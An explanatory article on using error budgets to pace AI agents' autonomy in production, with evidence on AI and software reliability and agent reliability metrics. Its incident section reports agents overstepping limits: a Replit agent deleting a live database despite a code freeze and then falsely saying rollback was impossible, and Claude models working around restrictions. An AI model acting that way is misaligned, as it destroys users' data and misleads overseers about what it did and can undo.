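# Balancing reliability and speed when AI agents are given more autonomy in production

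## What are error budgets, and why would anyone apply them to AI agents?

An error budget is the amount of failure an organisation agrees in advance to tolerate from a service over a stated period. The idea comes from site reliability engineering (SRE), a discipline that began at Google in 2003 and uses measured reliability targets to run software services. While a service has budget left, its developers may keep changing it. Once the budget is gone, they stop making changes and work on reliability until the service recovers.

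Organisations now let AI agents (AI systems that can use tools to take actions) work in production, on the live systems that users and customers depend on. They have to decide what an agent may do without a human's approval, and how quickly to let it do more. If they go too slowly, people spend their days approving routine work, but if they go too fast, the agent makes mistakes on live accounts before anyone knows how often it makes them. Some engineers and researchers have proposed using error budgets to set the pace. The proposal is easier to judge if you know what problem Google invented error budgets to solve.

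### The quarrel between developers and operators

Companies traditionally split software work between developers, who write the software, and operators, who keep it running. Google's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of its book on SRE, describes how this split creates conflict. Developers want to launch features, but most outages follow from a change, such as a new feature, configuration or kind of traffic, and operators don't want anything to break while they are on call. Operators therefore slow changes down with launch reviews, which sometimes check for every problem that has ever caused an outage. Developers respond with fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" and "incremental updates", which avoid the review.

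Google's *Embracing Risk*, a later chapter of the same book, traces the quarrel to how companies judge the two groups. They judge developers by how quickly the product moves and operators by whether the service stays up. The groups also have different information, since developers know how much work a release takes and operators know what state the running system is in. So they argue about how much to test, how often to release, and how long to try a change on a small share of real traffic before extending it (a canary release). Most teams settle into an informal balance, but nobody can show that it is a good one, and it may only reflect who negotiates better.

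Google's answer was a number that both sides agree on before the argument starts.

### Indicator, objective, budget and burn rate

A service level indicator (SLI) is a measured quantity that shows how well a service works. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter in the workbook that followed the SRE book, recommends building it as a ratio of good events to all events, such as successful requests over total requests. A service level objective (SLO) is the target for that indicator over a stated period, say 99.9% of requests over four weeks. The error budget is the failure that the objective leaves room for. Google Cloud's *Alerting on budget burn rate* gives the formula:

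error budget = (1 − SLO) × eligible events in the period

With a 99.9% objective, a service that receives 3 million requests in four weeks may fail 3,000 of them. If a single outage causes 1,500 failures, it uses half the budget.

Teams can also measure an error budget in time. Over 30 days, or 43,200 minutes, a 99.9% objective allows 43.2 minutes of downtime. Google's *Availability Table* gives 3.6 hours for a 99.5% objective and a little over four minutes for 99.99%. Google mostly counts requests instead, because a service that runs in many places around the world is nearly always up somewhere, so minutes of downtime mean very little.

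The burn rate is how fast a service uses its error budget, calculated as the observed failure rate divided by the failure rate that the objective permits. At a burn rate of 1, the budget runs out exactly at the end of the period. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* uses the example of a 99.9% objective over 30 days. If 0.2% of requests fail, which is twice the permitted rate, the budget lasts 15 days. If 1% fail, the burn rate is 10 and the budget lasts three days. A total outage has a burn rate of 1,000 and uses up the budget in 43 minutes.

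Teams use burn rates to decide how urgently to react. Google suggests paging an engineer when a service uses 2% of its 30-day budget within one hour. Thirty days is 720 hours, so the service has used 14.4 hours' worth of budget in one hour, a burn rate of 14.4. If the service uses 10% of the budget in three days, a ticket for the next working day is enough.

In the practice Google describes, the product manager sets the objective, a neutral monitoring system measures the result, and releases continue as long as some budget remains. Developers can take risks while they have plenty of budget, but when it has nearly run out they start asking for more tests and slower releases themselves, because an empty budget would stall their own launch. Operators give up "zero outages" as a goal and instead share the developers' aim of releasing as many features as the budget allows.

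### Why the target is below 100%

Engineers who use an error budget agree to accept some failure. Google holds that 100% reliability is the wrong target for basically everything, with pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as notable exceptions.

Part of the reason is that users can't see the difference. They reach a service through a laptop or phone, a home network and an internet provider, all of which fail more often than a good service does. Google measured the background error rate of internet providers at between 0.01% and 1%. If a service already fails less often than that, making it more reliable does almost nothing for its users.

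A further step in reliability may also cost a hundred times as much as the step before it. In Google's example, the owners of a service with $1 million in revenue consider raising its availability from 99.9% to 99.99%. If every request is worth the same, the extra 0.09% brings in $900, so the project makes sense only if it costs less than that.

For agents, the most important objection to a 100% reliability target is that it prevents change. Google calls change the number one source of outages, and its engineers attribute roughly 70% of outages to it, so a team that must stay at 100% can never update anything. Google also treats its targets as ceilings for the same reason. It wants a service with a 99.99% target to beat that target, but only slightly, because a wide margin means the team has passed up improvements it had room to make.

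How far below 100% to set a reliability target is a business decision. After buying YouTube in 2006, Google gave it a lower availability target than its products for companies, because YouTube was growing and changing fast and new features mattered more.

### What happens when the budget runs out

An objective has little effect if nothing happens when it is missed. Google therefore asks for a written error budget policy, which lists what must happen when the budget runs out and who must do it. The product manager, developers and operators all have to accept the policy. The product manager agrees that performance below the objective is bad enough to justify engineering time, the developers agree to reduce risk when the budget is gone, and the operators agree that they can maintain the objective without burning out. If any of them disagrees, they revise the indicator or the objective.

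*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out such a policy for an imaginary game service. If the service has overspent its budget in the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases, except security fixes and fixes for the most urgent bugs, until the service is back within its objective. If one incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, the team must write a postmortem, an account of what went wrong, with at least one top-priority action to fix the root cause. Disagreements about the calculation go to the chief technology officer.

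During the freeze, the developers must work on reliability if their own bug put them over the error budget. If a company-wide network failure was the cause, they may keep building features but can't release them yet. Thurgood adds that the policy is meant to give a team permission to drop feature work when the data justify it, not to punish the team.

A Google Cloud scenario shows why the stopping rule needs to be firm: releases can continue through a long run of errors even when everyone acts reasonably. A service has unexplained errors, and after about seven days the operators bring in the developers. Together they guess that the cause is a performance problem. The fix reaches production on day 16 and doesn't work, and by then two weeks of daily releases have made it impractical to go back to the old version. On day 20 the service exceeds its 30-day error budget. The operators then stop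 releases, and two developers and an operator look for the cause.

A freeze like this is crude, and Google mentions gentler measures, such as slowing releases as the budget gets low. Either way, somebody must have the authority to stop a launch.

### Agents, autonomy and three kinds of velocity

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, like running code or sending messages to other agents. According to *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), ordinary automation follows a fixed sequence of actions that engineers can list in advance, while an agent chooses its own way to a goal and may do things its designers never specified. Testing before release is therefore less useful for predicting what an agent will do afterwards.

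An agent's autonomy is separate from its ability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. An organisation can make a very capable agent stop and ask at every step, or let a weak one run alone on a simple, narrow task. The organisation grants this kind of autonomy and can take it back, and *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) calls it a "budgeted privilege".

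People who talk about the "velocity" of agents may mean any of three things:

- **Working speed** is how fast agents get work done. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, describe how Google is preparing its operations for a projected fourfold rise in development speed as AI writes more of the code.
- **Rate of change** is how often the agent itself changes, for example when a team swaps the underlying model, rewrites the instructions or adds a tool. This is the closest relative of the release speed that developers and operators fought over.
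- **Growth of permissions** is how fast the list of things the agent may do without approval gets longer.

The three can change independently. A company can double the number of cases an agent handles without giving it new permissions, or widen its permissions while the model and the workload stay the same. The main subject here is the growth of permissions, which often happens without an explicit rule. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports a study by Anthropic of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run with all actions automatically approved in about 20% of sessions, and they gave it more freedom as they gained experience. Permissions can also expand for many people at once. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that in August 2026 the company changed the default on several plans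 so that the agent no longer asks before each action.

### The refund agent

A company might use an agent to decide customers' refund requests by looking up each order and applying the refund policy. The agent makes 20,000 decisions in 30 days, and the company's objective is for 99.5% of them to be acceptable. The error budget is 0.5% of 20,000, or 100 bad decisions. If 1% of the decisions are bad, the burn rate is 2 and the budget runs out after 15 days.

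The company faces a similar disagreement. The manager who pays for the agent wants it to settle more refunds alone, since every refund that waits for a clerk costs money and annoys a customer. The people responsible for the accounts want a clerk to check refunds first. *Beyond Code Generation* describes how either side can be wrong, using software work as its example: a company can waste an expensive engineer on repetitive, well-checked tasks that an agent could safely do, or it can let an agent work alone on tasks where its mistakes are hard to detect or do a lot of damage. Without an agreed measure, the company will probably settle the matter by negotiation, as software teams used to.

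Telukunta and colleagues propose tying an agent's autonomy to the error budget. While budget remains, the company widens what the agent may do alone. As the budget runs down, the company moves decisions back towards human review, and when nothing is left it stops widening the agent's autonomy. Google already does part of this. When one of its agents proposes an action in production, the risk check that Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe takes the current state of the error budget into account.

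It is not obvious that the method carries over to agents. SRE developed around services that typically fail by giving no answer, whereas an agent can answer promptly and be wrong. The worked example in *Implementing SLOs* counts a request as failed only if the server returns an error code in the 500 range. By that measure, a refund agent that replies to everyone within a second but pays half of them the wrong amount has no failures. A customer can usually try again when a web page fails to load, but when an agent pays the wrong person, the money has left the account. An agent can also repeat a mistake across many accounts before a human notices, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that its failures can reach further and spread faster than a human operator's. Even for ordinary services, a plain count of failures can mislead. Google compares a contacts application that sometimes fails to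 show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger, a failure serious enough to justify taking the whole service down. Telukunta and colleagues would count policy breaches, overspending and invented facts that lead to actions against the agent's error budget, along with conventional failures, but this requires a person or system to recognise a bad decision after the agent has made it.

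## Does faster work by AI agents make systems less reliable?

Nobody has measured this well for agents in general. Almost all the evidence comes from software development, where companies have used AI longest and already count their changes, failures and repairs. Surveys and some vendors' data link heavier use of AI with more failures. The most careful independent study found no sudden drop in quality, but it had no data on outages. In the incidents reported in the news, an agent's permissions usually mattered more than its speed.

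### Speed and stability before AI

DORA is a Google Cloud research programme that surveys people who build and run software. It scores software teams on throughput and instability. Throughput is how many changes a team gets into production and how quickly, including how quickly it recovers from a failed release. Instability is how often releases go wrong, measured by the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned and made in response to an incident.

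DORA's researchers have disputed from the start that a team has to give up some stability to get more speed, a belief that underlay the old quarrel between developers and operators. In 2013 they found that releasing several times a day was reasonable, and that reliability seemed to require smaller and more frequent releases. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) calls the trade-off a myth. It sorts respondents into seven groups, and the two with high throughput and low instability make up nearly 40% of the sample. Another 15% are stable but slow.

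This is good evidence that a team can be both fast and stable, but weaker evidence about what happens when a given team speeds up. Teams that do well on both scales tend to have automated tests, quick feedback and systems that they can change one part at a time, and those practices probably produce both the speed and the stability. Buying a coding agent increases the number of changes a team makes without adding those practices.

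### What DORA found about AI

DORA's 2024 survey suggested that AI reduced both the throughput and the stability of software delivery. The researchers estimated that for every 25% increase in AI adoption, throughput fell by 1.5% and instability rose by 7.2%. Gene Kim, who worked on the 2013 research, called the result an anomaly that needed explaining.

DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 people in June and July 2025. Unlike in the earlier findings, people who used AI more reported higher throughput. They also reported better code and better products, but still more instability.

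DORA found no sign that instability is less harmful for heavy users of AI. Instability normally goes along with worse products and more burnout. DORA tested whether this link was weaker among heavy users of AI, as it should be if teams that work faster can also fix their mistakes faster.

Their explanation is that AI speeds up coding while testing, approval and release stay as they were. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the order was unsurprising, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second. If Harvey is right, instability should fall once the rest of the process catches up, but the 2025 survey can't show whether it will.

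DORA hasn't yet settled the matter with newer data. The latest report listed on its website in July 2026, *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), draws on the 2025 research. It tells companies to expect a temporary dip in productivity and a period of instability after they adopt AI. Developers have to learn the tools and check the output, and the testing and approval steps have to handle more code. The guide's sample calculator shows a loss of $344,000 from extra downtime (InfoQ, 2026). The calculator assumes that the share of failed changes rises from 5% to 6% after adoption, and any company can replace that assumption with its own numbers, so the loss is an illustration rather than a finding.

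### Why the survey can't show that AI causes failures

DORA compares people who share the same traits, environment and processes to see whether those who use more AI report different results. This comparison accounts only for differences that the researchers measured. A team whose product is growing quickly may both adopt AI early and break things often. A team with constant outages may turn to AI because it has more repairs than it can handle, in which case the instability came first. DORA describes its data as a snapshot, and a single survey can't show which of these explanations is right.

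The measurements have problems too. Respondents report both their own use of AI and how well their team's releases go, and people can be badly wrong about how AI affects their own work. DORA cites a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% more efficient. DORA's adoption score also combines how much people rely on AI, how much they trust its output and how often they use it to solve problems. A high score therefore means that a person has taken to AI, not that their company lets software act alone.

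That last gap matters most here. In DORA's survey, 61% of respondents said they never used AI in "agent mode", where it works in the background and may make changes without direct oversight. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) notes a similar skew in academic research, where the vast majority of real-world studies look at assistants inside a programmer's editor. The best-known result on AI and instability is therefore mostly about people who wrote code with AI help in mid-2025, and applying it to agents in late 2026 is quite speculative.

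### What the vendors' data add

Companies that sell development tools can see what their customers' systems do, so their data doesn't rely on self-reports. But they also have a financial interest in alarming results, because worried readers may buy their products.

CircleCI (2026), whose product automatically builds and tests code, analysed 28 million automated runs from September 2025. The average number of runs per day had grown 59% in a year. Most of the growth came from the busiest teams. The top 5% went from 6.8 to 13.4 runs a day, while the median team's runs grew 4% and the bottom quarter showed no measurable increase.

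Thoughtworks, a consultancy that sponsored the report, highlights less favorable figures from it. Developers usually try out changes on separate "feature branches" and then merge them into a main branch, from which the team releases software. The median team had 15% more runs on feature branches and 7% fewer on the main branch. Only 70.8% of runs on the main branch succeeded, the lowest share in five years, and teams took 72 minutes on average to recover from a failure.

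A failed run often means that a test caught a fault before the software reached anyone, so failed runs would also rise if the tests were working well and had more bad code to catch. A 70.8% success rate therefore doesn't establish that production is becoming less reliable. The figures show strain on the people and machines that check code, but they don't measure how much harm got past those checks.

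Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work, does claim that reliability has suffered. Its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* cites 2026 data showing 242.7% more incidents per pull request (the bundle of changes a developer submits for review before merging). Merged pull requests per developer rose 16.2%, bugs per developer rose 54% and the median review time rose 441%. If the first two figures describe the same developers, incidents per developer have roughly quadrupled (3.43 × 1.16).

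The fourfold figure would be alarming if correct, and it is by far the worst in this literature. It also seems inconsistent with the company's earlier findings. In 2025 Faros AI reported that AI assistants led to 98% more merged pull requests while delivery metrics for the whole organisation stayed flat. Customers may have changed how they log incidents, or the two analyses may compare different things. Until someone outside the company can check the data, the figure justifies little more than a look at one's own incident log.

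### Human review slows the gains and may protect reliability

Two academic studies help explain why coding speeds up so much more than delivery does.

Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton studied 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, using data from Jellyfish, which sells engineering analytics. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that developers with AI wrote 30% more code and opened 23% more pull requests, but the amount of finished software didn't rise significantly. Reviews took 10.48 days on average instead of 7.03. Jellyfish wrote of an earlier version of the paper that code quality didn't seem to suffer, but TechRadar reports that the researchers argue AI-generated code needs substantially more corrections. Both can be true if reviewers catch the extra faults, which would also explain some of the added review time.

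Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found the same narrowing among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where most open-source programmers share code. For agents that edit code alongside a developer, IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports increases of 741% in lines of code, 65% in pull requests and 20% in releases. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and at zero the two are useful only in fixed proportions. At 0.25, more AI output achieves little unless human effort also increases.

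This is partly good for reliability, because the slow human steps also stop bad changes, though commentators mostly treat it as a disappointment. But it makes the existing record a poor guide to what would happen without those steps. If a company sees stable failure figures, concludes that review is a waste of time and removes it, it may be removing one of the reasons the figures were stable.

### A company that reviewed less

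*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company that reduced human review. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. They met that target in April 2026, and by then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

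The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The company used automated reviewers to make up the difference. The share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Human reviews also became less detailed, with reviewers leaving a written comment on 21% of pull requests at the end, down from 39% at the start.

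The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if lighter review had let a lot of bad code through. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change was merged, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He et al. take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

I would trust this study more than the vendors' figures on whether AI code is obviously broken, because the researchers compared developers with themselves over 28 months and the company had no part in the analysis. But the study is a much weaker guide to production reliability because, as the researchers acknowledge, reversals and quick fixes miss outages, slow-growing defects and code that nobody will be able to maintain. The company may also have put its AI label on safer changes, and its conditions favoured AI, with no limits on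 spending and many new code repositories.

The researchers estimate that as a developer's use of AI reached the level of April 2026, the developer's pull requests rose to 1.8 times the earlier level and reversals to 1.4 times. The share of bad changes fell, but their total number rose. An engineer who reports only the share will say that quality improved, even if an operator who is woken up for each bad change is now woken more often.

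For users, as for operators, the number of failures matters more than the failure rate. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a month and 5% of them fail, causing five failures. If agents let the team make 400 changes and the failure rate stays at 5%, it has 20 failures, and it would have to cut the rate to 1.25% to get back to five. Every failed change uses up some of the error budget, even when the failure rate is low. Greater speed is therefore safe only if changes become less likely to fail, or failures become smaller or shorter.

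Agents can also cause problems by using a lot of computing capacity, even when none of their changes are bad. *GitHub's August Outages Show Growth Is Outpacing Infrastructure* (Smith, 2026) links five GitHub outages in August 2026 to growth in Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, and Actions, its service for running automated builds and tests. Many companies release their software through GitHub, so an outage there can stop them from releasing fixes to their own systems.

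### AI can also shorten outages

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Google's use of AI to help repair systems. When an incident begins, an AI system reads the monitoring data, logs and records of similar past incidents, then gives the engineer on call a likely cause and steps to check it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report an A/B test at Google that compared incidents with and without this help. The help cut the mean time to mitigate, which is the average time it takes to stop the harm, by 10%.

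Google also has AI-powered "investigation dashboards", which collect the relevant evidence for an incident on one screen. With these, the time to mitigate "supported incidents" fell by roughly 44%. This reduction is much bigger, but the evidence for it is weaker. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't describe an A/B test for it, and the dashboards probably support familiar kinds of incidents, for which product teams have already written automated checks. These may have been getting quicker to fix anyway.

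If incidents are otherwise alike, they use budget in proportion to their number multiplied by their length. Cutting the length by 10% therefore makes room for 11% more incidents without using more budget (1 ÷ 0.9), and cutting it by 44% makes room for 79% more. If the fourfold rise in development speed that Google expects brought four times as many incidents, engineers would have to fix each one in a quarter of the time to stay within the same budget. A 10% saving is worth having, but it would offset only a small part of the planned acceleration.

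In the A/B test, the AI gave advice and a human decided what to do with it, so the result also supports a narrower claim than "agents make systems more reliable". Google lets an agent carry out repairs alone for minor incidents, under a scheme of autonomy levels, but the published time savings come from the advisory tools.

### Why more changes make rollback harder

The standard way to stop the harm from a bad release is to roll back to the last version that worked. This is a good first move because engineers can do it before they understand the fault, but it depends on few other changes having been made since that version.

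If a team releases eight changes a day and takes six hours to notice a fault, two more changes will have gone out by then, and somebody can check whether it is safe to lose them. At 32 changes a day, eight more will have gone out. Some of these may be security patches or fixes for other bugs, so restoring the old version can bring back problems the team had already solved. Later changes may also depend on earlier ones. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem". The service in the Google Cloud scenario had the same problem at a human pace, because two weeks of releases had followed the fault.

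More frequent changes also cause problems for slower release methods. A canary release has to run long enough for a fault to appear. If four times as many changes arrive, the team must let them queue, monitor each for less time, or test several at once without being able to tell which one caused a fault. Google's solution is to automate the monitoring, so that a change can spread as soon as there is enough evidence that it works.

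For faults that still get through, Papapanagiotou and colleagues recommend two substitutes for rollback. One is the feature flag, a switch that turns off one piece of a program and leaves the rest running. The other is to "fix forward", with AI writing and releasing a targeted patch. Flags seem safer, provided that developers add them before they need them, because a patch is another change, written in a hurry, that can itself fail.

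Rollback helps even less when an agent acts on customers' accounts. The refund agent makes about 670 decisions a day. Say the team changes its instructions on Monday and the agent starts to misread the deadline for returns, then on Tuesday the team adds a fraud check. If someone notices the misreading on Wednesday, restoring the version from before Monday's change removes the fraud check too. It also doesn't undo the roughly 1,300 decisions the agent has made in the meantime. The company can restore the old instructions in a minute, but it has to find the wrong payments one by one and ask for the money back.

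### Four incidents

Individual cases are more useful than aggregate figures for understanding how agents do damage, although companies and reporters disagree about two of the four cases below.

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, an online programming service, deleted a live database that held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for founders of software companies, was using the agent to build an application. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent in the conversation to change nothing without permission, but no technical control enforced this. After the deletion, the agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically. It also promised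 a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change the code.

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing Amazon employees, reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption at the company's cloud business in December 2025. Engineers had reportedly let Kiro change a live system, and it chose to delete and rebuild the environment. The employees said that the agent had the same permissions as its operator and that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval.

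Amazon rejected the paper's account of the cause. It said that a person had misconfigured a role, the set of permissions under which the work ran, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. According to Amazon, the interruption affected one service, which customers use to examine their costs, in one region. The company denied the paper's claim that a second AI-related event had hit its cloud business. It later made peer review mandatory for access to production.

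According to the same reporting, Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked whether they did. A target like that rewards use regardless of the results, but nobody has shown that the target contributed to the interruption.

Amazon's retail website and app failed for nearly six hours in early March 2026, and many customers couldn't complete purchases or see prices. Amazon blamed a faulty software deployment. The Financial Times then reported on an internal briefing note that described a run of incidents, each affecting many users or systems, and listed AI-assisted changes among the contributing factors. The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior colleague to sign off AI-assisted changes.

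Amazon disputed both points. It said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and that AI-written code had caused none of them. In that incident, it said, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal document. Amazon also said it had not introduced the sign-off rule. By Amazon's account, then, a person rather than an agent held the dangerous access in March, and the process lacked a check on the advice or the resulting change. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and the briefing note is not enough evidence to count the six-hour outage as an AI failure.

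In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, the models worked around a restriction when they should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

### The model, the permissions or the review?

Amazon's defence of Kiro is partly fair. If a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment, the role was too broad whoever used it. But this shows only that a human *could* have done it. Most engineers who want to fix a cost-reporting tool would hesitate before deleting its environment, and companies have relied on that hesitation as a safeguard without writing it down. Broad permissions that were tolerable for experienced staff may be much less tolerable for an agent that chooses drastic solutions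 more often. A single incident can't establish whether Kiro does.

In the Replit case the model was clearly at fault, since it went against an explicit instruction and then gave false information about the recovery. Anthropic's cases also point to the model, because it found ways around restrictions rather than using access that someone had left open by mistake. A better model would have helped in all of these cases. But it is hard to see how anyone could have relied on having one, since Replit's users had no way to know beforehand how often the agent would ignore a freeze.

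Changes to permissions don't have this weakness. With a separate development database, the Replit agent could have misbehaved in the same way and destroyed only test data. A narrower role would have stopped Kiro from deleting the environment. This is presumably why Replit and Anthropic responded by restricting access, and why Amazon tightened access to production even though it denied that AI was at fault.

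It is harder to judge whether review would have helped. A second engineer would probably have questioned a plan to delete a live environment. But requiring approval does little if the reviewer has no time to read the plan. A reviewer at the company that He and colleagues studied had twice as many pull requests to review as before, and might have approved it without comment.

None of the four cases shows that an agent caused harm because it worked fast. They fit better with expanded permissions as the cause, since somebody gave a system access to something valuable before anyone knew how it would behave there. Speed makes this problem worse indirectly, by leaving people less time to check and more changes to untangle afterwards.

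We also can't infer from the incidents how often agents fail. Newspapers report the deleted database but not the thousands of tasks that went well, and they may miss errors that no customer noticed. A company deciding what its own agent may do needs to know both the number of failures and the total number of tasks.

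## How is an agent's reliability measured?

Most published tests of AI agents report only the share of tasks the agent completed. A company that wants to let an agent work alone also needs to know whether the agent would succeed again on the same task, whether anyone can tell in advance which tasks it will fail, how much damage its failures do, and whether anybody would notice them. Researchers have started to measure these qualities separately, and agents have mostly done worse on them than their average scores would suggest.

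### Two agents that are right 90% of the time

Suppose a company tests two agents on ten kinds of task, and both succeed 90% of the time. The predictable agent always succeeds on nine kinds and always fails on the tenth, while the erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on every task.

The company then gives each agent the same task eight times and requires success every time. The predictable agent still passes on nine out of ten kinds of task, so its average is 0.90. The erratic agent passes with probability 0.9^8, or about 0.43.

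Researchers write this measure as pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts. Many benchmarks instead report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With eight attempts, the erratic agent's pass@k is almost 100%. That may be a reasonable measure for a programmer who can test eight versions of a program and keep one that works, but it is misleading for a refund agent because the company pays out on the first attempt.

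The two kinds of failure also call for different remedies. At its 99.5% target, the refund agent makes 100 bad decisions in 20,000. If all 100 involve orders that customers paid for partly with gift cards, the company can send those orders to a clerk and leave the rest to the agent. If the 100 have nothing in common, the company has no such group of orders to reassign. Either way, the agent uses the same amount of error budget, so the company can't identify the kind of failure from the budget alone.

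### How errors add up over a long task

An agent usually takes many steps to finish a task, and one wrong step can spoil the result. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent of each other, then:

chance that every step succeeds = p^n

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish about 36% of its 20-step tasks without a mistake. If the refund agent takes five steps to settle a request, each step has to succeed 99.9% of the time for 99.5% of its decisions to be right.

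Steps are rarely independent, though. Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, calls the formula an upper bound in practice, because real errors are often correlated and can cascade. But with the most familiar kind of correlation, the formula underestimates reliability. If the same few difficult cases cause nearly all the errors, most errors occur in runs that have already failed, and the other runs stay clean. In the extreme case, an agent gets every step right in 95% of its runs and every step wrong in the other 5%. Its average per step is still 95%, but it completes 95% of its tasks rather than the 36% the formula predicts.

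The formula can also be too optimistic. An agent that makes exactly one mistake in every 20-step run gets 95% of its steps right but never completes a task without a mistake. So an agent that averages 95% per step could complete anywhere from 0 to 95% of its 20-step tasks without a mistake. The formula also treats every mistake as final, but some agents check their work and fix their mistakes.

It is a useful warning about long tasks, but it gives a poor estimate of how often a particular agent will finish one. Measuring that requires testing complete tasks, as METR does for its time horizons. However, those horizons give the length of task that a model completes half the time, and a 50% success rate is too low for a refund department.

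### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, Princeton University, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to separate reliability from average success. It examines how engineers judge systems in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people, and identifies four recurring concerns. Consistency is whether a system behaves the same way when someone repeats a task under the same conditions. Robustness is whether it still works when conditions change. Predictability is whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail. Safety, which the paper defines narrowly, is how much harm the failures do.

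They then turned these concerns into twelve measures, each running from 0 to 1, with 1 the best score.

| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of successful runs on a task |
| | Choice of actions | Similarity between runs in the mix of actions |
| | Order of actions | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions |
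| | Resources | Falls as cost, time and tool use vary more between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with failing tools ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| | Wording | Accuracy with paraphrased instructions ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
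| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)² |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no rule violation |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity of the tasks with a violation |

On outcome consistency, the predictable agent from the earlier example scores 1 and the erratic agent 0.64. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0. The measure is meaningless without accuracy, because an agent that fails every task every time also scores 1. It also overstates consistency when the number of runs is small. With five runs per task, the erratic agent would score about 0.71 on average, because it would succeed in all five runs on 59% of its tasks and appear perfectly consistent on them.

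Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. A refund agent that reports 99.5% confidence in every decision, and is right 99.5% of the time, is perfectly calibrated. But a clerk who has time to check 200 decisions can't use those scores to choose which ones, because they are all the same. The agent also needs discrimination, which means reporting lower confidence in the decisions that turn out wrong.

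Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall score as the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and they measure predictability only by the Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination. This choice is questionable because they present their measures as independent of accuracy, yet the refund agent with the useless 99.5% confidence scores 0.995 for predictability because it is rarely wrong. An agent that was right 60% of the time and always reported 60% confidence would be equally uninformative but score 0.76. Some of any improvement in the overall score may therefore come from higher accuracy.

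### What improved between 2024 and 2026

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason through several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service. The agent changes bookings and issues refunds for an airline, and another model plays the customer. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser's group used only the other 26.

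Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also had a language model write five paraphrases of each task, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They introduced faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of tool calls. They also renamed data fields and changed date formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model checked the records of the agents' actions for broken rules.

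Over these two years of releases, overall reliability improved only a little. The gains on τ-bench were moderate, and on GAIA there were hardly any. The average hides very different trends:

- **Calibration** improved noticeably, most clearly in the Claude models.
- **Rule compliance** improved markedly, and the most capable model from each company broke the fewest rules.
- **Discrimination** generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.
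- **Outcome consistency** stayed low. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run.

Agents chose similar kinds of action from one run to the next but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a problem in more ways. The scoring may also contribute, since a weak model that fails a hard task every time gets a perfect consistency score on it.

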